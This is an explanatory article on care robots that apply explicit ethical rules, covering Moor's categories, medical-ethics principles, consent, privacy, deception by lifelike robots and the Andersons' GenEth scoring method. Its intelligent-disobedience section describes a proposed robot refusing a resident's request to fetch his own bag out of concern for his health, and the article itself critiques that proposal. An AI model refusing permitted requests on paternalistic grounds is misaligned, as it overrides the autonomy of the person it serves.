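# Care robots that follow explicit ethical rules without having moral status

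## What is a care robot, and what does it mean for it to follow explicit ethical rules?

A care robot helps look after ill, disabled or old people by giving physical help, monitoring them, reminding them of things or keeping them company. Engineers have designed care robots for hospitals, care homes and private homes, and much of the interest in them comes from the expected shortage of human carers. A robot that spends hours near a frail person with no supervisor in the room will eventually have to act when somebody's welfare or wishes are at stake. For example, a patient may refuse a tablet, or a woman who has fallen may ask the robot not to tell her daughter. Some researchers therefore want the robot to carry ethical rules and consult them before it acts. Although the robot would apply duties towards the people around it, these researchers do not consider it a person or think that people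 owe it anything in return.

### Kinds of care robot

Lifting is among the heaviest work in care. Robear, a bear-faced prototype that the Japanese research institute RIKEN presented in 2015, could lift a person out of bed and lower them into a wheelchair. Other machines, such as LEA, a wheeled support about a metre tall, help people who can still walk. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (Khaksar, Saplacan and colleagues, 2023) includes LEA in its review of 20 research projects from 2008 to 2021.

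The same review describes robots that fetch, monitor and remind. Care-O-bot 3, about a metre and a half tall, can recognise and grasp objects. Kompai, a smaller robot that appears in at least four of the projects, detects falls and records medical data. Hector, from a 10.7-million-euro project that ran from 2008 to 2012, reminds its user of appointments and tasks and has a tray on its back. Companion robots differ in that they need not do any chores. The best known is probably Paro, a furry robot seal from Japan that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it.

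These categories overlap a good deal. Hector also monitors the house, and Care-O-bot 3 also gives reminders. People tend to imagine a single robot butler that does everything. Misselhorn writes in *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024) that researchers expect such a system in the home to bring food, drink and medication, help a person sit up or get from the bed to the living room, assist with washing, react to a fall, and provide some therapy and entertainment. In 2024 she found prototypes of this kind but nothing on the market.

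Khaksar and colleagues found that most care robot projects focused on what the robot could do and on the robot as a commercial product, with only limited attention to ethics.

### Machine ethics and the ethics of using machines

Should a care home let a camera robot watch a bedroom at night? May it cut the number of night nurses once the robot arrives? Those are questions about what people should do with machines, and they belong to what Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, call by far the larger branch of AI ethics. Machine ethics is the smaller branch. It is the study of how to make machines themselves behave ethically, as distinct from how people should use them. A machine ethicist wants to know what the robot in the bedroom should do when the resident gets up at three in the morning and tells it to go away, and also how to write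 software that does it. (The labels are a mess. Poulsen and colleagues use "robot ethics" for the larger branch, while other writers use the same phrase for machine ethics.)

A robot could do well by the standards of machine ethics and still be the wrong thing to use. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, the philosopher James Moor (2007) imagines a robot that is competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal. She would probably still want to decide for herself, and Moor thinks she would be justified. Machine ethics is concerned with how well the robot chooses, but a better algorithm does not settle whether anyone should use the robot to make that choice.

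Machine ethicists disagree about how much ethical decision-making to give machines. The eight researchers who wrote the 2019 paper agree that the research is worth doing, but on little else. Adam Poulsen wants care robots to make ethical decisions, but only within limited situations that their designers set in advance. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, pioneers of the field, would keep a human in the loop wherever people disagree on the ethics. The roboticist Alan Winfield treats the work as a scientific experiment and is sceptical about using such machines in the real world.

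### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The standard vocabulary comes from a 2006 paper by Moor, who restated it for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). He calls the four kinds "agents", meaning anything that acts, including software.

An *ethical-impact agent* is a machine whose actions do people good or harm, whether or not anyone intended those effects or thought about ethics when designing it. Moor's example is a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An alarm clock is also one, both when it wakes a diabetic for her insulin and when its battery fails and she sleeps through.

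An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples include cash machines, which have to pay out the right amount, and devices that warn pilots when the ground is close. In a care home, one example is a patient lift whose motor stops when the force on the sling passes a fixed limit. The engineers chose the limit to prevent injury, but the lift contains only the number and no information about injury itself. If the patient says she would rather stay in bed, the lift cannot take that into account. Khaksar and colleagues included a project in their review only if its robot had safety features such as speed control and an emergency stop, so every robot they describe is at least an implicit ethical agent by Moor's standard.

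An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical rules or duties and uses them to choose its actions. Moor describes this as acting *from* ethics and not merely *according to* it. He expects the machine to identify the ethically relevant information in a variety of situations and, when principles conflict, to work out a resolution that fits the facts. For example, a care robot might store two duties, to respect a refusal and to prevent harm. If a patient refuses a tablet, the robot retrieves both duties, checks its records for what the tablet is and what happens if she misses it, and uses that information to decide whether to drop the matter or call a nurse.

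A care robot that follows explicit ethical rules can be hard to distinguish by its behavior from one that doesn't. Suppose two robots both remind a patient to take her heart medicine at eight o'clock, and both call the nurse at half past if she hasn't. One runs on a timer. The other calls because it has calculated that, by then, the risk to her outweighs her wish to be left alone. If the medicine were a vitamin pill, the first robot would still call the nurse, but the second would not, because missing a vitamin does almost no harm. The second robot can also give a reason that mentions the patient, while the first can only report the time. Moor thinks a robot's justifications would be better evidence of its competence than how often it matches human decisions, because people disagree about ethics.

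He also concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree, which seems right. A programmer could give the timer robot a list of drugs, then add an exception for patients who are asleep, then another for patients who have already spoken to a doctor. At some point the list becomes a set of ethical rules, but there would be little point in arguing about which entry made it one.

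Explicit rules do not guarantee good behaviour. Moor counts the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories as explicit ethical agents because they consult three laws before acting. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Moor points out that a robot that took this literally might interfere with many ordinary plans, since most plans carry some risk. For example, a care robot with only that law would have reason to stop an old man from walking to his garden.

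In 2007 Moor still called explicit ethical robots futuristic, but the first attempts at explicitly ethical software were already under way. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) includes a 2006 program among these attempts. The program advised health workers on what to do when a patient refuses treatment, but it was a proof of concept that its makers never tested with users in a real setting.

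The fourth kind, the *full ethical agent*, has consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning that its thoughts are about things. The standard example is an ordinary adult human. A nurse is a full ethical agent, and other people can hold her responsible for what she does. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield describes the step from impact agents to implicit agents as relatively small and the step from implicit to explicit as much bigger, with "a huge gulf" between explicit and full agents.

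Designers of ethical care robots are mostly not trying to build full ethical agents. In their part of the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons say it is good that their machines are not full ethical agents, because they do not want a machine that can act unethically and they want the blame for bad behaviour to fall on the humans who designed and built it. Misselhorn says that such machines are moral agents only "in a functional sense", and compares them to a chess program. An explicit moral agent processes information about its options and picks one by moral criteria, much as a chess program processes information about the position on the board and picks a move that helps it to win. Such a machine follows its norms without reflecting on them, whereas a nurse who finds a rule cruel can object to it.

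One objection is that the programmers are then the ones making the moral decisions. Misselhorn answers that the programmers of a chess program do not prescribe each move, and could not, since the best programs play far better than they do. This answer is fair for a system that learns or weighs many factors, but less convincing for a care robot with a dozen rules, because a patient programmer could probably write down in advance what the robot will do in nearly every case the rules cover.

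### Acting on moral reasons and having moral status

Moral status is different from moral agency, which is the ability to act on moral reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines moral status as mattering morally for one's own sake, even if only a little. A dog has moral status if there is some reason to spare it pain for its own sake, regardless of the effect on anyone else. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, take this to mean that the dog's pleasures and pains count toward that total. Many other philosophers add that mistreating such a being wrongs it, and that people owe it better treatment.

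Something can have moral status without being a moral agent. A newborn baby cannot act on moral reasons, yet almost everyone thinks that a person who neglects the baby wrongs it. The care robot is supposed to be the reverse case, because it acts on moral reasons in the functional sense but cannot be wronged. Philosophers dispute whether that combination is coherent.

A visitor who kicks a care robot damages the care home's property and may frighten the residents, so the home could sensibly make a rule against it. But these reasons all concern somebody other than the robot, so they give it no moral status. Kant argued similarly that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead to the mistreatment of humans. On one common view, moral status depends on having interests. A car has none, because nothing can go well or badly for the car itself. If the same is true of a care robot,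 then on this view it has no moral status either, however many duties its software contains.

The word "consent" causes confusion here because it could refer to the patient's consent or the robot's. The patient's consent is her voluntary agreement to what happens to her, based on an understanding of what it involves. A patient with dementia may hold out her arm for the blood-pressure cuff without understanding enough to give legally valid consent. Her gesture is then assent, an expressed agreement that falls short of consent. The robot's consent would be its own agreement to do the work, or to let somebody switch it off and rewrite its rules. Designers of this kind of robot do not attribute such consent, rights or freedoms to it. Moor says that ethical robots short of full agency would have no rights, and that people could repair or reprogram them. If a visitor orders the robot to hold a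 resident down and it does not comply, this is because one of its rules has blocked the action, not because the robot has withheld consent.

### Prima facie duties and the four principles of medical ethics

The duties in such a robot often come from moral philosophy by way of medicine. The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross introduced the idea of a prima facie duty in *What Makes Right Acts Right* (1930). Such a duty binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. Ross gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose. If breaking it would let him help the victims of an accident, he should break it, but the promise still carries some weight. He lists duties to keep promises, repair one's own wrongs, show gratitude, be just, do good to others, improve oneself and avoid injuring others, and he does not claim that the list is complete. He thinks the duty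 not to injure is stricter than the duty to do good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) adds that a large enough benefit can still outweigh the duty not to injure. Ross gives no formula for weighing duties. He says a person studies the situation and forms a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty matters most, so his account gives little help to someone programming a robot.

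The American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published a shorter list for medicine in 1979, and each of their four principles is also prima facie.

- Respect for autonomy means leaving people free to make their own decisions. As *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* summarises it, it also asks for something active: carers should give people information and make sure that they understand it.
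- Beneficence means doing good and preventing or removing harm.
- Non-maleficence means not inflicting harm. Earlier guidelines for research on human subjects had put this under beneficence. Beauchamp and Childress separated the two, in part because they held, in a passage that *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* quotes, that duties not to injure others are "more stringent" than duties to benefit them.
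- Justice means sharing out the benefits and burdens of care fairly.

All four principles can apply when a patient refuses a tablet. Respect for autonomy is a reason to accept the refusal, at least if she understands what she is refusing. Beneficence is a reason to ask again if the tablet would do her good, and non-maleficence strengthens the case for calling a nurse if she will come to harm without it. Justice also matters when the robot looks after a whole corridor of patients, because the others have to wait if it spends twenty minutes persuading one.

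## What ethical decisions does a care robot face?

Many of a care robot's decisions are less clear-cut than what to do when a patient refuses a tablet, where both the patient's wish and the tablet's purpose are clear. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, reviewed what scholars and ethics councils have written about social robots for older people, meaning robots that mainly keep people company or connect them with others. They searched four databases in February and March 2023, screened 1,518 publications and kept 248. They counted an issue if it touched on one of the four principles of medical ethics or a fifth principle, explicability, which is roughly the demand that people can understand how a system works and who is responsible for it.

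The reviewers sorted the results into opportunities, hazards and unsettled questions. They grouped the opportunities and hazards by whether they affect people receiving care, carers and care homes, or society. This gave 60 broad categories, and many topics appear as both an opportunity and a hazard. For example, a robot that watches for falls may let a woman stay in her own home longer, but it also watches her all day.

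The thirteen unsettled questions matter most to someone writing rules for a care robot. They include when a robot may act without consent to protect someone, who decides for a person with cognitive impairment, and whether the benefits of deception can justify it. Leineweber and colleagues do not try to answer them. They describe the arguments without weighing them, do not grade the quality of the publications, and warn that much of the debate consists of "speculative hope and fear".

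### Fetching things, and refusing to

*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) works through a single request to a care robot. The paper was a contest entry at ICRA, a large annual robotics conference. Mohammed, who lives in a care home, has breathing problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room, and the bag may contain cigarettes.

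The proposed robot would handle this by "intelligent disobedience", a term that comes from guide dogs, which trainers teach to disobey an unsafe command. It has five steps:

1. The robot has standing objectives, such as the health of the residents.
2. It works out what Mohammed wants now, which is to relax.
3. It infers how he plans to get it. The robot offers him chewing gum that is already in the room, and he insists on the bag, so it concludes that he wants to smoke.
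4. It compares this plan with the standing objectives and finds a conflict, because smoking could make his breathing worse.
5. It looks for a way out, which could be anything from another way to relax to ignoring the order. Here it apologises, says it cannot fetch the bag, and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

The wording matters because a blunt refusal could worsen Mohammed's depression. If a visitor asked for the same bag, the robot would simply say that the home does not allow smoking.

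The third step is shaky, as Paster and colleagues acknowledge, because the bag might contain a phone that Mohammed wants for entertainment. They also concede that their method assumes he shares the goal of protecting his health, when he might prefer to smoke if the choice were his. This is a big concession because the ethical problem is the conflict between his health and his freedom. The home's smoking ban is a better reason to refuse than his health, since smoke also harms other residents. But the ban doesn't stop him from having the bag, so the robot could bring it, remind him of the rule and tell a nurse. In his own house there would be no ban, and the case for refusing would be even weaker.

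Austria's bioethics commission would let a robot go quite far to protect an old person's safety, according to a 2018 statement quoted by Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, the preprint of the review. The robot could turn off a forgotten hotplate or stop someone climbing on a wobbly chair. It could also take fattening food away from a person who should watch their weight, or prevent them from pouring a third glass of wine. Someone who forgot the hotplate presumably wants it off, but stopping the third glass goes against what the person wants. Johnston (2022), in *Ethical Design and Use of Robotic Care of the Elderly*, is uneasy even about the chair, because preventing the fall takes away some of the person's choice and dignity.

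Requests for other people's property are easier to judge. If Mohammed asked for another resident's wallet, tablets or medical file, the robot should refuse, and hardly anyone would disagree. Explaining the refusal is harder. Paster and colleagues want the robot to give reasons when it refuses, but saying "those are Mrs Weber's heart tablets" would reveal something about Mrs Weber's health. Whether the robot should hand over a knife depends partly on where the resident asks for it. In the dining room the request is normal, unless the resident has a mental illness that makes giving them a knife dangerous.

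The entry presents a design but no results, so it is still unclear how a real person in Mohammed's position would react to the refusal. Paster and colleagues suggest testing the design in simulation and in a video game where one player is the resident and another is the robot.

### Cameras, bedrooms and health data

Falls in the bathroom are dangerous, and a camera could detect them, but it would also film people undressed. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes a study in which Kim and colleagues put this dilemma to medical staff and caregivers. The medical staff worried about the older person's dignity and wanted the filming to stop as soon as the person asked. The caregivers thought they had to observe the person to do their job, even if that meant some loss of dignity. Kim's team then designed software that analyses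 joint movement in the images instead of storing camera data. This reduces what could leak, but it doesn't resolve the objection of someone who wants no camera in the bathroom at all.

Some people may prefer a robot to a human helper. Leineweber and colleagues report the argument that a robot may intrude less than a human in the same room because it has no personal interest in what it records. Participants in *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025) accepted monitoring if it matched the user's needs and frailty, so a monitoring setting chosen after a hip operation should not stay on forever.

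In a nursing home study, Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders about a robot that would find residents, remind them of therapy and walk them there. One resident thought it was enough for the robot to knock on a bedroom door and then come in, while another said that it "should not simply enter the room without permission". No single rule suits both, so the robot would need a setting for each resident.

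Suppose a daughter stops the robot in the corridor and asks whether her father went to physiotherapy. She may be able to help if he didn't go, but he may not want her to know. One resident in the study expected the robot to keep their conversations confidential. The carers broadly agreed, but they wanted the robot to tell staff about a resident's physical and mental condition. Therapists wanted to hear about refusals. Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents could come to feel that staff are watching them through the robot. One carer also said that health and family should not be discussed in the hallway, where anyone can listen.

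Paster and colleagues cite a proposed revision of Asimov's second law, under which a robot "must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles". This works well for strangers, who should be told nothing about a resident's health, and for the nurse on duty, who needs to know about a fever. It works less well for relatives, because the fact that a woman is a resident's daughter does not show that he wants her to have his medical details. A sensible default would be to tell relatives nothing about his health unless he has agreed, or they have legal authority to decide for him and need the information to do so.

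### Consent, capacity and assent

Lancaster (2023), in *Care robots in residential homes for elderly people*, argues that both robots and human nurses must get a patient's consent before they provide care. Care without consent can reduce a patient's dignity, and she thinks these losses can add up to something devastating. On this view, a robot that washes and lifts people would need to ask for consent many times a day, and a signature on the day of admission would not be enough.

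People would probably find it tiresome at times if a robot asked before acting. Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture, often wanted the machine to ask before it moved or closed a drawer. But they welcomed help without a request when their hands were full or in routines such as taking medication.

Consent requires capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, or communicate a choice. The Act presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise choice alone does not show that they lack it. A woman with dementia may be able to decide whether to have a bath but not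 whether to sell her house. She may also be able to make a decision in the morning that she could not make at night.

A field marked "lacks capacity" in the robot's records would therefore be wrong for some decisions and out of date for others. The robot could postpone a bath until the time of day when she is usually clearer, and report signs of confusion to a nurse, but a person should assess her capacity. If she lacks capacity, someone else has to decide. Under the 2005 Act, this may be an attorney she appointed earlier or the carers involved, who must act in her best interests and consider her wishes and feelings.

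Assent matters because permission from somebody else does not tell the robot how the person feels at the moment. Suppose a woman cannot give legal consent, so her attorney has agreed to a robot washing her. If she pulls her arm away, she has not withdrawn legal consent, but the robot should still stop and call a carer. But her assent does not authorise a treatment that nobody with authority has approved. Wasic, Erzgräber and colleagues (2024), in *What helps, what hinders?*, worked with a focus group in Germany on a robot for dementia therapy. The group wanted the project to respect the autonomy of people with dementia and their proxies in decisions about taking part and sharing data. Each meeting had ten to twelve members, including one resident with dementia, and the moderator asked for this resident's opinion of every function they tested.

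Johnston says that informed consent to robot care "appears illusory", because the information is complex, relatives who want a rest may push for the robot, and the older person's ability to keep choosing may be in doubt. *Knowledge Isn’t Power* adds that a robot that smiles or hesitates can trigger social instincts in people of any age, so that they respond to it as if it were human. These are good reasons to ask for consent again after the robot has been in the house for a month, but they do not show that consent is an illusion for the many older people whose minds are sound.

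A robot may have to act without consent or assent. If a man is unconscious on the floor, it should call for help, and almost nobody would object. People disagree about what it should do when the person is awake and wants something else.

### Stopping someone from leaving

An old man with dementia puts on his coat at two in the morning and walks to the front door. He may think he is going to a job he left thirty years ago. Letting him go would respect his freedom of movement but expose him to the cold and the traffic.

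The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports a survey by Kyung Hee University's AgeTech institute in which 30.8% of 104 people aged 65 and over wanted technology to deal with the effects of cognitive decline, such as problems with gas, door locks and wandering. The respondents were living in the community, however, and people who want this help in principle may feel differently when a robot stops them from leaving.

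The nearest case in Zhong and Schmiedel's study was the walk back from therapy. Some residents wanted to go alone, and one did not want to burden the robot. A carer replied that some residents cannot judge the danger and that "safety comes first". The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper put autonomy above all other values in their framework for robot companions in the home. They and their colleagues later took scenarios to focus groups of older people and carers in several countries, who agreed that autonomy should come first except where safety was at risk. This exception is so broad that, applied literally, it would keep a frail man indoors permanently, much as Asimov's first law would.

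Zhong and Schmiedel urge designers to look for solutions that protect people without taking away their sense of independence. At the front door, the robot could ask the man where he is going, offer to walk with him as far as the garden, and alert the night nurse, all without stopping him. Blocking the door would stop him, and could also frighten him or knock him over. The 2005 Act allows carers to restrain a person who lacks capacity only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to him, and only in proportion to how likely and how serious the harm is. A nurse who knows the man can judge this much better than a robot can. The robot might still be justified in keeping the door shut for the two minutes she needs to get there, particularly if there is a busy road outside.

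### Letting someone believe that the robot is alive

*Social Robots for People with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants who had dementia. Many participants treated the robots as living things. They asked what a robot ate, worried that a robot cat was injured because it never jumped, and checked a crying robot baby for a wet nappy. In some studies, participants became distressed. One person screamed and searched for a robot dog when staff took it away to clean it and change the battery. Others became upset because a robot cat's meowing sounded like a request they could not meet.

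People's beliefs also shifted. One participant saw a robot cat as a machine on some days and as a real cat on others. Another told Paro, the robot seal, that he loved it, and then remarked, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet." Most of the evidence comes from observations by researchers and carers, so it is hard to say whether he was deceived or playing.

Staff contribute to the illusion. Only seven of the 26 studies describe how anyone introduced the robot. In four of them staff or researchers called it a robot, in one they treated it like a human baby, and in two they left open what it was. In another study, carers got a person out of bed by saying that the cat was waiting. None of the studies reports telling participants the truth afterwards.

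Ethicists disagree about when a lifelike care robot deceives patients. Amanda and Noel Sharkey hold that creating the illusion of a mind in a robot is inherently deceptive. Sorell and Draper count it as deception only when the design explicitly misleads someone into believing that the robot is a real person or animal. Miller (2020), in *Human Rights of Users of Humanlike Care Automata*, argues that future robots that people cannot tell from humans would by their nature deceive patients and violate their dignity, and he wants public policy to protect patients from them. Lancaster describes a subtler problem, "fake compassion", in which a robot appears to care for a patient but does not.

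Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), however, point out that dementia carers often need white lies and misdirection to give care without causing distress or loss of dignity. Wang and colleagues mention a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her that he was going shopping. For *Robot Dilemmas*, Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues interviewed care workers who frequently have to respond when residents misperceive robot cats. Perhaps a robot may tell kind lies too, but the husband knows his wife and can see how she reacts. Wang and colleagues doubt that robots can read such cues well enough to judge when a lie is appropriate, and nobody has settled who is responsible if a robot's lie goes wrong.

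A reasonable rule would limit what the robot says without requiring it to correct what the person imagines. The robot would not have to correct a woman who calls it her puppy, but it should not tell her that it loves her, and if she sincerely asks whether it is alive, it should say no. The rule stops working well if she forgets the answer and is heartbroken each time she hears it. The staff and family would then have to decide what to do, and they might take the robot away.

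### What patients and carers ask for

Older people in the Korean survey also reported their worries. The most common was difficulty of use (41.3%), but 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies and 29.8% about having fewer visitors. In a separate survey of 115 nursing-home workers, the greatest demand was for help with moving people, for example from bed to wheelchair. So the task staff most want help with involves the physical contact that nearly a third of the older people worried about.

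Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, surveyed 298 care workers online, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. The workers watched videos of four robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, measure vital signs and help people walk. Average overall ratings were between 5.5 and 6.6 out of 7, though the workers rated the bed and vital-signs robots a little lower on ethics than the other two. Their intention to use such a robot was much weaker, at 3.5 to 4.9. Both groups were sceptical about robots in psychiatric and children's wards, where a patient might not understand what the machine is and panic. They also wanted staff to be able to step in, and asked who would take the blame for a mistake. The findings are limited because the workers judged the robots from short videos and the survey did not include patients.

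Zhong and Schmiedel's participants agreed that a resident who refuses therapy has the last word, which is a rule a programmer could use. Everybody except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade the person first, and one therapist said that staff always try at least twice. Two relatives wanted the robot to be firmer, and one of them said it should politely show "some authority". The study covered 23 people in one home, so it is weak evidence of how common these opinions are, but it does show that a rule about refusals has to specify how often the robot may ask.

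### Who should set the rules?

Paster and colleagues leave the choice of ethical rules to designers, and list this as a weakness of their method. Designers have their own priorities. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a second study cited as Kim et al., in which experts from care services and the robot industry ranked the social values of care robots. The experts ranked technological innovation near the top and autonomy lower, whereas Sorell and Draper's focus groups had put autonomy first except when safety was at risk.

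Families know the patient, but they also have interests of their own, as Johnston's worry about tired relatives shows. Staff see the daily risks, but they also benefit when residents are easy to manage. The patient has the strongest claim to set the rules about her own body, room and data. Residents in Zhong and Schmiedel's study wanted to choose which of the robot's services they used, for example by accepting the reminder without the escort. But a patient cannot set every rule alone, since a robot in a shared corridor also affects her neighbours. Paster and colleagues offer no method for handling conflicts between users' wishes.

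Johnston discusses a proposal for hospitals and care homes to have robot ethics committees that would write policies and advise on hard cases, such as a patient who cannot consent. She also points out that developers who regulate themselves face little accountability when they break their own rules, which is an argument for legislation. Law is too coarse to set how often a robot may remind Mrs Weber about physiotherapy, but it could ban the sale of robots that give health data to strangers or lock people in without a human deciding to. Within such limits, the care home could set rules for shared spaces, and each resident, or whoever legally decides for her, could set the rest.

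Private homes are harder cases because they have no committee. An old man living alone may have only the manufacturer's default settings and a son who set up the robot in an afternoon.

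## How can a robot weigh conflicting duties to a patient?

Whoever chooses a care robot's duties, some of those duties will conflict, and Ross left no formula for weighing them.

The most obvious formula adds up the good and bad effects of each action. In 2005, computer scientist Michael Anderson, philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen used this approach to build Jeremy, an advice program named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. As Misselhorn describes it, the user lists the people an action would affect, rates the pleasure or suffering of each from −2 to 2, and gives each effect a low, medium or high probability (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8). Jeremy then finds the action with the best balance of pleasure over suffering. Christopher Cloos's proposed Utilibot would apply the same idea to a single user and rely partly on measurements such as pulse, blood pressure and blood oxygen.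 It might spot a heart attack early, but Misselhorn objects that it would collect large amounts of sensitive data and that Cloos does not consider the user's privacy.

The Andersons came to doubt that utilitarianism could handle fairness and switched to Ross's prima facie duties. To decide which duty carries more weight, they collected cases in which ethicists agree on the right action and had a computer work out a principle that fits all of them.

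### Scoring a refusal

The method begins with the ethically relevant features of an action, such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. The robot has a duty to minimise or maximise each feature, for example to minimise harm and maximise benefit. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give an action a positive number for each duty it satisfies and a negative number for each duty it violates. The further the number is from zero, the greater the satisfaction or violation.

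In the main example, a patient refuses medicine and will come to harm without it. The robot can either notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or notify no one.

| | Minimise harm | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | 1 | −1 |
| Do not notify | −1 | 1 |
| Difference | 2 | −2 |

Notifying prevents some harm but goes against the patient's wishes, so it scores 1 on harm and −1 on autonomy. Not notifying scores −1 on harm and 1 on autonomy. The ethicists judge that notifying is right here, so the program subtracts the scores for not notifying from those for notifying. Notifying comes out two degrees better on harm (1 − (−1) = 2) and two degrees worse on autonomy (−1 − 1 = −2).

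These two numbers add up to zero, so the robot could not decide by simple addition. Its decision comes from the ethicists' verdict, which the computer extends to patients the ethicists never considered.

### From verdicts to a principle

The Andersons' program for this is GenEth, a "general ethical dilemma analyzer". It uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that infers logical rules from examples of right and wrong answers. The ethicist enters the right answers, and GenEth reverses each one to produce a wrong answer. GenEth starts with a principle so loose that it accepts every answer. It then raises the minimum score differences that an action needs until the principle rejects all the wrong answers. If this also excludes a right answer, the program adds an alternative clause that accepts it.

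*GENETH* (Anderson and Anderson, 2013) describes a session on medication reminders. The program, GenEth, starts with no duties. The ethicist enters a case involving harm, and GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm. It then prompts for a case with the opposite verdict.

The ethicist describes a case in which a medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable. If the patient does not want it now, the robot should not notify anyone. Because the right action provides less benefit than the wrong one, GenEth wrongly infers a duty to *minimise* benefit. The ethicist rejects this, so the program records a duty to maximise benefit. But the right action is then no better than the wrong one on any duty in the program, which GenEth treats as a sign that a feature is missing. The ethicist adds respect for autonomy to both this case and the earlier harm case.

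In the next case, a medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish. The ethicist thinks the robot should notify, although the scores are the same as for the comfort medicine. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist resolves it by scoring benefit from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1. The scales for harm and autonomy don't change.

The result is the principle that Anderson and Anderson print in the healthcare paper. If Δ stands for the score of notifying minus the score of not notifying, then notifying is ethically preferable when at least one of these clauses is true:

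- Δ minimise harm ≥ 1
- Δ maximise benefit ≥ 3
- Δ minimise harm ≥ −1, and Δ maximise benefit ≥ −3, and Δ maximise respect for autonomy ≥ −1

The principle gives the following results for the three cases:

| If the patient goes without the medicine | Δ harm | Δ benefit | Δ autonomy | Preferable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He comes to harm | 2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| He is a little less comfortable | 0 | 2 | −2 | Do not notify |
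| Debilitating symptoms continue | 0 | 4 | −2 | Notify |

The harm case satisfies the harm clause, because 2 is at least 1. The comfort case satisfies none of the clauses, because there is no difference in harm, the benefit of 2 is less than the required 3, and the autonomy difference of −2 is below the last clause's minimum of −1. Reversing the two actions changes the differences to 0, −2 and 2, which satisfy the last clause. Not notifying is therefore preferable, because the patient's autonomy outweighs the benefit of notifying.

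*GENETH* adds a fourth case, in which the patient does not respond to the reminder. The medicine again offers only a small benefit, but silence might mean that something is wrong, so the ethicist wants the robot to notify. This judgement conflicts with the comfort case until the ethicist adds a duty to maximise interaction. The longer principle has an extra clause, Δ maximise interaction ≥ 1, and its last clause also requires Δ maximise interaction ≥ −1.

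### What the principle gains, and where it is weak

A simpler method would be for the robot to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, reply that they had already proved that such weights cannot capture the relationships between duties. That may be true of their earlier work, but weights of 3 for harm, 2 for autonomy and 1.5 for benefit give the right answer in all three medicine cases.

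The better argument for the principle is that people can inspect it. If a patient's daughter asks why the robot called the nurse, the robot can show her the clause that decided the matter and the case from which GenEth derived it. She can dispute either one much more easily than she could dispute a weight of 1.5.

She might well dispute the harm clause. In cases with scores like these, the robot notifies the nurse if missing the medicine would cause any harm, however strongly the patient objects. An earlier program, MedEthEx, had a finer scale for autonomy. Misselhorn describes a patient who understands the consequences and refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. Accepting his decision scores +2 on autonomy, −1 on avoiding harm and −1 on doing good, while continuing to persuade him scores −1, +1 and +1. The medication-reminding principle has no +2 for autonomy, so it cannot distinguish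 this refusal from a casual one. The damage is limited because the robot only reports the refusal, and the nurse can still accept it.

The principle also gives odd results outside its training cases. If notifying were one degree worse than not notifying on harm, benefit and autonomy, the last clause would still count notifying as preferable. The harm clause would count not notifying as preferable, so the robot would treat the two actions as tied even though notifying is worse in every respect. If three actions differ only in autonomy, with scores of 1, 0 and −1, the middle one ties with both of the others but the action with 1 beats the action with −1, so the principle does not produce a proper ranking. *GENETH* calls verdicts on untested cases provisional, and more training cases would probably close some of these gaps.

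### EthEl and the Nao robot

A reminder robot also has to decide when to act, because the harm from a missed dose depends on how late it is. According to Misselhorn, a doctor or nurse using EthEl, the Andersons' medication reminder system, enters when the patient should take the medicine, how much good it would do, and how much harm missing it could cause and how soon. EthEl uses this to recalculate how far each duty is satisfied or violated as time passes. It issues a reminder, or notifies relatives or a medical service, once that becomes the preferable action.

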